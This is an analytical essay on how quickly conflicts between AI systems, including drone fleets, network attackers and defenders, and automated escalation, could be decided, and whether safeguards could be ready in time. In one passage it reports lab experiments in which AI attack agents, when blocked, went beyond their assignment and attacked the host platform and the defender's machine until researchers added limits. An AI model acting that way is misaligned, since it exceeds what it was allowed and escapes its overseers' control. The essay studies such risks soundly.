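# How fast AI systems could fight each other, and whether safeguards can be in place in time

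## What does it mean for a safeguard to arrive in time?

An AI-on-AI conflict is hostile action in which AI systems on both sides choose most of the moves without waiting for human approval. The opponents might be drone fleets, programs that break into computer networks and programs that guard them, or AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them. People who study such conflicts worry most about speed. Software can choose its next move in seconds, while a treaty or a new air defence takes months or years to put in place. Whether a safeguard arrives in time depends on how long the conflict takes to reach its result and how long the safeguard takes to get ready.

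### Who would be fighting

Among conflicts between state forces, Russia's war against Ukraine comes closest to the definition of an AI-on-AI conflict. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a New York Times report about a drone strike in July 2026. Experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine's defence minister says a new interceptor technology automates 95% of the work of shooting down a Shahed, a type of Russian attack drone, from launch to kill (Levytska, 2026, *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine*). Both sides therefore use AI in their weapons, but a Ukrainian operator still selects the interceptor's target and gives the command to engage (NV, *Ukrainian drones now autonomously intercepting Shaheds, DM Fedorov says*).

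The complete version has been described only in fiction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote one such story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. In it, states put border fleets of tens of millions of drones under AI control. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software, and each automated reprisal crosses the next line. The story describes a mechanism but gives no measured speeds.

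*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory experiments that set an AI attacker against an AI defender on practice networks imitating companies and public agencies. In the main experiments, both ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker got an opening instruction and no tactical advice after that. On a network modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender contained the attack in 48 minutes, before the attacker had taken over any machine.

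AI systems that fight for goals of their own remain hypothetical. Critch and Tsimerman reserve the last of their five categories for killings that an AI system itself intends. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in their October 2026 paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that resources and continued operation can help a system towards many different objectives, though not every capable system must seek power. Two systems with incompatible objectives might then treat each other as obstacles, even without hostility. The closest observed behaviour comes from an exercise by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. When the defences blocked their attacking agents, the agents widened their attack to the platform hosting the exercise and to the defender's own machine, until the researchers wrote explicit limits into their instructions. Those agents were pursuing an assigned goal too far, so the exercise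 doesn't show AI systems fighting for goals of their own.

### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits or stops harm from a conflict. It can be a restriction on one's own systems, a defence against the other side's systems, or an agreement between the two sides.

Limits are the easiest to describe. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes a cap on how quickly military models may update themselves without human oversight, and a "human buffer" that keeps a person in or over the loop in key geopolitical decisions. The essay's concern is flash war, a rapid escalation caused by automated systems reacting to each other before people can step in. But a limit slows the side that adopts it, and a side that fears a faster opponent will want to drop it.

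Ukraine's interceptors are an example of a defence. A pre-positioned defence is one that its owner has installed and tested before the conflict starts, and that is ready to use. A prepared belligerent is a side whose defences, reserves and response plans are all ready when the conflict starts.

An agreement needs the other side's consent both to begin and to last. The United States and Iran, at war since 28 February 2026, agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). By 9 July they were trading fire again, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). People negotiated and broke that agreement, so it is only an analogy for AI systems. Bargaining theory has two devices designed with AI systems in mind. A surrogate goal is a harmless goal given to an AI system so that others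 threaten that goal instead of what the system's owner values. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

### Four speeds

Talk of war "at machine speed" runs together four quantities that can differ by factors of thousands.

Experiments suggest that AI can speed up deciding. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, a general told Breaking Defense (2025). That makes the AI tools about 400 times as fast per plan, though some of their plans would not have worked. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the follow-up, DASH 3, machines produced plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best system's plans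 were viable, against 48% of the human ones. These figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff and compare the best machine with typical human performance, so they probably overstate the machines' advantage somewhat. People still made the final decision.

A weapon's speed is a separate matter and often has little to do with AI. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. The reduction comes from the drones' airspeed, so an equally fast drone without AI would leave the crews just as little time.

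For most safeguards, the speed that matters is the speed of the campaign. A campaign ends at the decisive point, the moment after which the losing side can no longer change the result, even if fighting goes on. Time to outcome is the time from the first hostile act to the decisive point. Quick decisions and quick weapons can shorten it, but it isn't clear by how much. In the war on Iran, American commanders used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that merges sensor data and can draw up new target lists within minutes of a damage report (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After 38 days, the White House put the total above 13,000, or about 340 a day, a third of the opening pace. The campaign still took weeks, even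 though the software could produce target lists in minutes. Human officers were responsible for reviewing every target, so this was not an AI-on-AI conflict, but AI on both sides would not have made the aircraft fly any faster.

It is also unclear when, or whether, that campaign passed its decisive point. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back the same day and named a successor by 8 March, and six months after the first strikes Xinhua still saw little prospect of a settlement. Observers can usually date a decisive point only in hindsight, if at all, so any forecast of time to outcome is a guess about something that is hard to measure even in past wars.

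Fighting can also continue after the outcome is settled. Researchers can tell when this happens in the laboratory because they can see every machine. On the network where the defender contained the attack in 48 minutes, the attacker kept trying for about six more hours and gained nothing. The researchers ended the exercise after 6 hours and 53 minutes. Using the length of the fighting as the time to outcome would have given a figure more than eight times too long.

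### The timing condition

Two more durations complete the picture. Warning time is the time between the first recognised sign of a coming conflict and the first hostile act. Lead time is the time from the decision to have a safeguard until it works. Write L for lead time, W for warning time and T for time to outcome. A safeguard begun at the first warning is in time only if

L < W + T.

Suppose a defence has a lead time of ten days, and its owner orders it at the first sign of trouble. The first attack comes two days after that sign, and the conflict reaches its decisive point three days later, on day 5. The defence starts working on day 10, five days late, because its lead time is longer than the two days of warning plus the three days from the first attack to the decisive point.

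The defence would have been ready before the contest ended if the owner had cut the lead time to under five days, or had started work more than five days before the first sign. Starting six days before it, for example, would have made the defence ready on day 4, after two days of fighting but in time to affect the last day. Doubling the warning to four days would not have helped, because the defence would still have been ready three days after the contest ended.

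If the same conflict takes three hours instead of three days, the shortfall grows from five days to almost eight. If it takes three seconds, the shortfall hardly grows any further. Once a conflict is much shorter than the lead time, shortening it more barely changes the shortfall, and whether a safeguard arrives in time depends on the warning and on what was ready beforehand. But the difference between hours and seconds matters a great deal for safeguards that need only minutes.

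Such safeguards exist. In another set of tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the defender started at the same time as the attacker, with no warning. A single defender with access to all six machines on a network secured them all within minutes. The attacker captured nothing in an hour, whereas it had captured its first target in 29 minutes when there was no defender. In the notation above, L was smaller than T even though W was zero.

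The condition makes one optimistic assumption, that the owner acts at the first warning. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into four steps, which are to detect, understand, decide and intervene. Time spent understanding and deciding leaves less time to intervene. If officials in the example above debate for a day, a safeguard with a lead time of four and a half days will be late, though it would have been in time without the delay. The steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the cause, which saves time but leads to false alarms. An attacker may also keep the warning short on purpose. If a side gains from attacking before the other does, known as a first-strike advantage, it has good reason to hide its preparations and keep W close to zero.

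The deadline also depends on what the safeguard is meant to do. A safeguard meant to prevent the conflict has to work within the warning time alone, which is two days in the example. One meant to change who wins has to work within W + T. One that limits damage to civilians can still help after the decisive point, for as long as the fighting continues.

### Installed in time, and beaten anyway

A safeguard must meet the deadline to change the result, but meeting it is not enough. On the same six-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a defender that guarded only one machine at a critical point. It secured that machine within five minutes, long before the attacker's usual first success, but the attacker went through an equivalent, unguarded machine next to it and captured four of the six targets.

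A larger exercise, on an imitation company network, shows even more clearly that a faster defender is not always more effective. The defender got a 30-minute head start. Without any defence, the attacker had won in 4 hours and 11 minutes and taken over 11 machines. Against the strongest defender, it needed 12 hours and 9 minutes and took six machines. It still won, because the defender had changed many passwords but overlooked the factory settings on the monitoring system. When a smaller model defended the network, it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes instead of about two hours, but it left the important passwords unchanged and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defence. Each pairing was run only once, so the precise times deserve little weight, but the defenders' failures were obvious.

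Sometimes a defence holds with little help from the new safeguard. When the smaller model defended the healthcare and government network, the attacker again captured nothing, but many of the defender's measures were in places the attacker never went. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were in the network before the exercise began, were mainly what stopped the attack.

A defence that is in place on time can still fail to block an attack. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI agents that watch a small company network and can block traffic if their request passes a check on its form. The agents were in place on time in all 18 trials. In 13, they issued a valid block and contained the attack. In the other five they blocked nothing, four times because the agent's output failed the check and once because the agent chose to do nothing.

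### The same mismatch in AI development

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race on a longer timescale, between changes to AI systems and the institutions that are supposed to keep them safe. They write the mismatch as

τ_capability < τ_response,

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If a company gives its agents significant new powers every month and a proper review takes three, the inequality holds, and reviewers fall further behind with each release.

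Sienicki and Sienicki argue that safeguards have not necessarily failed when an AI system changes faster than new safeguards can be prepared. Existing restrictions may already cover the change. For example, an agent with no access to a weapon does not become dangerous in that respect just because it plans better. The developer can also hold back the new version until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency, since twelve trivial updates a year may require less of a safeguard than a single large one. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned about cases where developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects. Finding out whether this happens requires examining actual companies and their releases.

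Only part of this reassurance applies to a conflict. A developer can postpone its own release until the response is ready, but a defender doesn't have that option because it can't postpone the enemy's attack. The point about existing restrictions still applies, because a defence that already covers the attack needs no more lead time. It meets the timing condition however short the warning and however fast the conflict.

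## How quickly could a war between AI systems be decided?

Time to outcome is the hardest of the three durations in the timing condition to estimate, because nobody has yet fought a full AI-on-AI war. Some analysts fear that such a war could escape control within minutes, while others expect it to last as long as wars do now, or longer. They disagree largely about what sets the pace of a war. Faster decisions shorten wars if decision-making sets the pace, but AI may change their length little if the pace depends on moving, supplying and rebuilding forces and finding targets.

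### How a flash war would run

The idea of a flash war comes from stock markets. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre notes that high-speed trading programs have caused flash crashes, in which markets fall sharply within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, automatic rules that stop trading when a price moves too fast. Battlefields have no such rules, and Scharre warns that a flash war would be far worse than a flash crash. His argument has four steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

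How quickly a war could be decided depends partly on the decision cycle, the time a side takes to notice something, choose a response and order it. In US Air Force experiments, software drew up plans of attack many times faster than people did. An officer who has to approve every plan soon becomes the slowest part of the cycle. A side that stops requiring that approval may be able to act several times before a slower opponent has acted once.

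Each military keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two sides' rules against each other before their systems first meet in a crisis. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They worried about trivial triggers, such as a glint of sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket's flame.

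Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, explain why a first meeting between AI systems is so risky. Systems built on if-then rules can only follow the rules they have, so they often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. The paper also distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, for example because a machine malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't know that the act crosses the opponent's red line. If each side keeps its system's rules secret, inadvertent escalation can happen even when every program works as designed.

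Feedback can turn a single mistake into a war. If each side's system answers a hostile act with *g* times as much force as it has just met, then after *n* responses the force has grown to *g*ⁿ times the original act. If *g* is below 1, the exchange fades out. If *g* is 2, an attack by one drone grows to 1,024 drones after ten responses. Those ten responses take 20 seconds if machines need two seconds for each, but three hours and 20 minutes if staff officers need 20 minutes for each, which is long enough for the two governments to talk by phone.

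Those numbers are invented, but they show that whether the exchange grows depends on the rules the machines follow, while the cycle time determines whether anyone can interrupt it. Discussions of machine speed tend to merge the two. A military that can't risk slowing its machines down could still program them to respond with less force than was used against them.

The last step explains why both sides would hand over control. If speed decides who wins an exchange, a side that keeps people in the loop will lose to one that doesn't. Each government may therefore delegate because it knows or suspects that the other has. Horowitz and his co-authors expect the pressure to be greatest on states that doubt their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, because this doubt makes risky automation more attractive. On this reasoning, the side that feels weaker would have the most dangerous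 systems.

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without causing escalation. But in the famous near misses, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a person assessed the signal before any response, so we can't assume that systems without people involved would be as safe.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The comparison with markets relies heavily on the events of one afternoon, 6 May 2010. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed those events in a joint report dated 30 September 2010. That report is the main document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

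Prices had been falling all day on bad news about European debt. By 2.30 pm New York time, buyers were already scarce in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The value of waiting buy orders had fallen by more than half since the morning.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of that size, which it made partly by hand.

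High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They generally avoid holding large positions, and between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. they started selling too. Their selling raised the trading volume. The fund's program set its selling speed by volume alone, so it sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%.

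At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group was praising its own safeguard, but an outside advisory committee to the two regulators also concluded that the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

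The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms had switched off their trading programs when prices moved sharply, and some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. That left stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at prices so extreme that nobody expects to trade at them. Some shares of solid companies sold for a penny. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2.40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by about 3.00, and the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades after the market closed.

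The five-second pause met the timing condition because the exchange had installed it years before anyone needed it. But installation alone wasn't enough. The stock exchanges also had market-wide circuit breakers in place that day, and the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the fall was not broad enough to trip them. The first threshold was a 10% drop in the Dow Jones index.

Regulators spent the next three years working on fixes. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the preceding five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule covered the shares in the S&P 500 at first and all listed shares a year later. But it stopped trading only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

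In May 2012 the SEC therefore approved a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. For most shares the band extends 5% or 10% above and below that average, with wider bands for low-priced shares and around the market's open and close. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting trading across the whole market from falls of 10, 20 and 30% to 7, 13 and 20%, and based them on the broader S&P 500. The first phase of limit up-limit down was due to start in April 2013, almost three years after the crash, the worst part of which had lasted minutes.

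### A market has a referee

The crash shows that automated systems, each doing roughly what its owner asked, can together produce a result that none of the owners wanted, faster than people can react. This is the core of the flash war argument, and the evidence for it is good, but the rest of what happened in the crash is harder to apply to war.

All the E-Mini traders had to send their orders through one exchange, which could pause trading for everyone at once. No institution has that control over two opposing armies. If only one army pauses, the other can act unopposed for five seconds. Traders also had no wish to defeat the pause, but an enemy would study it and might time an attack to fall within it.

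The exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing clearly erroneous trades. But nobody can undo a missile strike after it has killed people, and an apology may not stop the other side from retaliating.

Markets also limit a crash because low prices attract buyers. The companies were worth about as much at 2.45 as they had been at 2.30, so buyers returned once they had a moment to look. In a war, damage may lead to more fighting, since it gives the victim a reason to retaliate and to fear worse to come. Even in markets, a short pause has limits. FOW reports the advisory committee's warning that five seconds might not be enough if big news had moved prices. A pause works best against a panic that has no cause, and an army that really intends to attack will still intend to after the pause.

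War looks safer than a market in one respect, which is that a physical exchange eventually runs out of weapons. A trading program can send and withdraw orders all day at almost no cost, while a drone fleet loses a drone with each one-way attack. Ten doublings are therefore possible only for a side that has a thousand drones within reach. Even so, this limit may come far too late to prevent a disaster.

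### Deciding and arriving

Weapons have to travel, and this limits how much faster decisions can speed up a war. Write the length of one attack cycle as

C = s + d + m,

where *s* is the time needed to find the target, *d* the time needed to decide and *m* the time the weapon needs to get there. Suppose that finding takes ten minutes, deciding 20 and flying 60, for a total of 90. If software cuts the decision to one second, deciding becomes 1,200 times as fast, but the cycle still lasts 70 minutes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part used to take.

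The imagined flash war slows down by the same arithmetic. If each side's drones fly for five minutes and each side responds only after it has been hit, ten responses take 50 minutes with machine decisions and four hours and ten minutes with human ones. The machines are then five times as fast, rather than 600 times as fast as in the earlier calculation. Fifty minutes is still very little time for a government, but it would give people a chance to step in.

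The fastest heavy weapons are ballistic missiles. On the path that needs the least energy, a warhead takes about 32 minutes to cover 10,000 kilometres, a typical intercontinental distance. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres offshore takes about 12 minutes, and a flatter path can shorten that. These estimates come from orbital mechanics and ignore the details of the powered climb, which change them by a few minutes at most. AI doesn't change the flight times, since ballistic missiles have steered themselves for decades.

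But flight time limits only how soon a weapon arrives. An early-warning system can react to a launch before impact, and the other side's system can respond in turn. If both sides had delegated the decision to fire to AI systems, they could commit themselves to an exchange within seconds, half an hour before the warheads landed. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, so the war might be decided before the first explosion, and any safeguard meant to prevent the exchange would have to work before the launches.

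According to Horowitz and colleagues, nuclear-armed states have so far limited automation on the submarines, aircraft and vehicles that launch nuclear weapons, so that people keep control over targets and the decision to strike. In 2019 the researchers thought it unlikely that cautious government bureaucracies would be among the first to trust machine learning with nuclear weapons. This view predates the current generation of AI systems, but the reasons for caution still apply, such as how easily false data can fool a neural network.

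Horowitz and his co-authors point out that weapons that take a long time to reach their targets could complicate attempts to end a war. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, reportedly has a top speed of 70 knots, so it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York even on a direct route. Two governments might agree to stop fighting while the torpedo was still on its way. Its owner could then stop it only through a communications link, which an enemy may be able to hack.

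### What takes time in a war

The need to move forces and supplies is the most obvious limit on how quickly a war could be decided, and drones have, if anything, slowed movement further. In late July 2025, Ukrainian servicemen described their supply problems near Pokrovsk, a town in eastern Ukraine, as critical, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. One serviceman said that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on the T0515 highway. Those few strikes were enough to make soldiers bring up supplies on foot. Weapons that quickly find and hit trucks can slow an army to walking pace, and if both sides have them, neither can easily advance to exploit a success.

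An AI system also can't attack what no sensor has found. Nuclear deterrence depends on this. Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive, Horowitz and colleagues write, largely because an enemy struggles to find them and track them until a weapon arrives. Machine learning could sort through sensor data faster, which might make the search easier. But an attacker attempting a disarming strike has to track every launcher and submarine at once, and missing a single submarine can ruin the strike.

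Weapons also run out. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field tens of thousands. At Ukraine's rate of loss, a fleet of 30,000 would last three months. A country building a million drones a year, Ukraine's goal for 2024, could replace that fleet in about 11 days. The article expresses doubt that American industry could build unmanned systems on the necessary scale.

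These delays lengthen a war only if the losing side survives long enough to benefit from them. Suppose one side loses all 30,000 of its drones in an afternoon while the other has 10,000 left, and the losing side's factories need 11 days to replace them. If infantry, minefields or a wide river hold the enemy back for that long, the war goes on with new drones. If nothing does, the war was decided that afternoon. Repairs also take time. A runway with holes in it can't be used until the new concrete has set, and whether its owner loses the war as a result depends on what the enemy can do in the meantime. A country with little territory and few reserves could lose quickly, while a large one with the same machines might hold out for years.

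The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows these brakes at work, since it took weeks even though software could list targets in minutes.

*Ghost in the Machine* goes further and argues that machines would make wars easier to start and harder to finish. Leaders who risk robots instead of soldiers have less to fear from a war, so they may enter one more readily. Losing robots would then hurt too little to make anyone give up. The article argues that political will breaks only when people suffer, so the fighting would return to killing people. It infers this from older wars, relying mainly on Thucydides, and no war between machines has tested it. It also overlooks the possibility that a government whose robots were a city's only defense might surrender once they were lost, before the killing starts.

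### Always ten years away

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, the political scientist Jon Lindsay joked that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. He argued that AI succeeds in business because it has plenty of data, many chances to train, and courts and contracts that keep its surroundings orderly. War is confusing, rare and lawless, so AI's success in business is a poor guide to how it would perform in battle.

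Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with a largely automated system. The planners wanted automation because people could not decide fast enough to intercept a missile, and today's enthusiasts want it for the same reason. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising the project, objected that the programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it had to work.

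Parnas also described how programmers make military software reliable by fixing it in the field. They flew out to ships by helicopter to work on it, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes. Better programming tools, including AI, can remove many bugs before a war starts, but programmers can't use them to find out what the enemy's decoys will look like.

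This is a strong argument against expecting automation to bring a quick victory, because that would require software that works the first time against an opponent who is trying to break it. It is a much weaker argument against the fear of a flash war. A government may install a system that it can't properly test, and a system that works badly can do damage by firing back at a false alarm. Lindsay notes that worries about automated escalation assume somebody can build the systems, but even a bad system could cause escalation. Altmann and Sauer's objection to autonomous weapons is close to Parnas's objection to the missile shield, and they treat the lack of realistic tests as a reason to expect disaster.

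Lindsay also predicts that AI will be used more readily for spying, sabotage and subversion than on the battlefield. Modern states increasingly fight this way, inside networks and institutions they share with their rivals, and those orderly surroundings suit AI better. Such contests tend to be long and ambiguous, with no decisive point that either side can recognise. If Lindsay is right, much of the future conflict between AI systems may consist of fast moves within struggles that last years.

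### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A small Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine when it exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. They found that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but that once it was close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

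According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a building near the station and blew up there.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, lists several reasons the investigators had to think that no pilot was involved. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain pictures it used to stay on course and code showing what kinds of target it was trained to attack.

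Most of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and only that side has described the code, which is the strongest evidence. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. An onboard computer doesn't prove that a drone picks its own targets, since earlier models also used AI to follow a target a pilot had selected. Still, some experts regard these deaths as the first of their kind, including Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

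It is also unclear how widely Russia uses such drones. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun to deploy them on a large scale in the region. But Kramer calls the system experimental, Ukrainian officials describe tests that began in May, and some of the drones failed to explode.

None of this made the drone faster. Both armies hunt drone pilots, and an army whose drones need no pilots avoids those losses. The new drones are also harder to notice. Zakharchenko reports that they may evade the usual drone detectors, probably because they are radio silent. In terms of the timing condition, they shorten the warning time but leave the time to outcome largely unchanged. The motive for delegation also differs from the one in the flash war argument. Russia seems to have removed the pilot because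 pilots are vulnerable, and no source suggests it did so to keep up with a faster machine.

The case partly supports Lindsay. A Ukrainian drone expert, Vadym Kushnikov, told Kramer that the drone's designers had trained it in virtual reality, which is one way around the shortage of data from real wars. This probably works best for standard industrial objects such as propane tanks, which look much the same everywhere. The building in the way was a detail of the real city, and it stopped the drone. The drone still killed three people, using a cheap computer that anyone can buy from a reseller, so weapons that choose their own targets are no longer ten years away.

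Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems, in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza, so both sides now have them, at least in trials. None of the reports describes one side's autonomous weapons reacting to the other's. That feedback is the most important step in the flash war argument, and it has not been observed in war.

### Could autonomy give people more time?

Automation might even slow a crisis down. Horowitz and colleagues argue that, used properly, it can give leaders more time to decide by processing warnings faster and passing on orders more reliably. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and officers need 12 minutes to check the warning and five to transmit an order, the president has 13 minutes to think. If software cuts the check to two minutes, the president has 23. These numbers are illustrative, but a gain in time is plausible because the software does the routine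 work and a person still makes the decision.

Uninhabited aircraft could also give a state more time to decide whether to fire. American B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have stayed up for 80. A state that could keep nuclear-armed aircraft in the air for days would worry less about losing everything on the ground in a surprise attack, so it would have less reason to fire at the first alarm. The same paper warns that such aircraft might fall out of control or into the wrong hands. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone, which was not carrying a nuclear weapon, came down in Iran.

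Extra minutes help only if leaders use them to think. People tend to defer to a machine that has always been right, which is known as automation bias. Leaders may come to trust a warning system that has worked perfectly through years of peace, but that record is weak evidence of how it would perform in a kind of war nobody has seen. A president who has 23 minutes but simply believes the screen doesn't benefit from the extra time. Commanders could also use the saved time to strike sooner. Automation probably does lengthen the time to decide for a state whose forces can survive a first strike, because it can wait, but a state that expects to lose its forces will be tempted to use the same software to fire first.

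### Times to outcome by domain

The ranges below are rough judgements. Outside the laboratory, nobody has measured how long a conflict between AI systems takes to be decided. The third column lists measurements and calculations relevant to each estimate, most of them from conflicts in which people made the decisions. The ranges assume that both sides can fight back. A surprise attack on an unprepared opponent could end sooner.

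| Domain | Plausible time to outcome | Measured or calculated | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Minutes to half a day for one small network | In the laboratory tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a defender contained one attack in 48 minutes, and attackers won others in about 4 to 12 hours | Any figure for the networks of a whole country |
| Missiles | About 10 to 90 minutes | Flight times of about 12 minutes over 2,000 km and 32 minutes over 10,000 km | Parnas's figure of 30 to 90 minutes for a missile war, quoted by Lindsay, and whether one exchange would settle the war |
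| Air and drones | Hours to months | 38 days of American strikes on Iran without a clear decision; an estimated 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost per month in 2023, cited in *Ghost in the Machine* | The lower end, where one fleet destroys the other and the loser can't replace it in time |
| Ground | Weeks to years | Strikes on two or three vehicles per day on one road, by one serviceman's count, forced soldiers to bring up supplies on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War; Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022 and was still going on in August 2026 | Whether robots on the ground would break such a deadlock or deepen it |
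| Industry | Months to years | 11 days to replace 30,000 drones, if a country really builds a million a year | How fast factories run by AI could rebuild, and how long they would survive attack |

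## How fast do attack and repair move in computer networks?

Computer networks are the one domain where people have measured many times how long both attack and repair take. Machines log events to the second, and security companies publish yearly statistics from their customers' logs. People directed almost all of the attacks in those statistics, so the figures are only a baseline for conflict between AI systems, which could well be faster.

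### Minutes to spread, weeks to fix

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second one. CrowdStrike, an American security company, put the average at 29 minutes for the criminal intrusions it tracked in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. Defenders can still remove an intruder who holds two machines, but their job gets harder with every machine after that.

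A second measure is the time between a fix becoming available and attackers using the flaw. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, studied 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and had been used by attackers. It found an average of five days, down from 32 days for 2021 and 2022. Attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws before any fix existed.

Defenders are much slower than attackers. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed about 54% of these flaws within the year, and the median fix took 32 days. The previous year's report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack.

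The five-day and 32-day figures suggest that defenders who start work when a fix appears are often too late for the flaws that attackers care about most. The 27-day difference between the figures isn't how long a typical network lies open, because Mandiant counted only flaws that somebody attacked, and most flaws are never attacked. The samples also cover different products and years.

### Which steps AI can speed up

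Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that whole attacks on networks are slow, though their individual steps can be fast. A scan or a download already takes only moments, and AI will hardly shorten it, since large neural networks are slow compared with other software. AI helps most with steps that take skilled people a long time, such as finding flaws and writing fixes. Decisions about whether to attack, and how much risk to accept, will stay slow as long as people want to make them.

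Amdahl's law applies here too, because the stages of an attack often depend on one another. Suppose an attacker needs six weeks to find a usable flaw and then two weeks to set up the accounts and rented servers that hide who is behind the attack. If AI cuts the search to one day, the two steps together still take 15 days. Attackers also slow down on purpose, because hurried activity sets off alarms.

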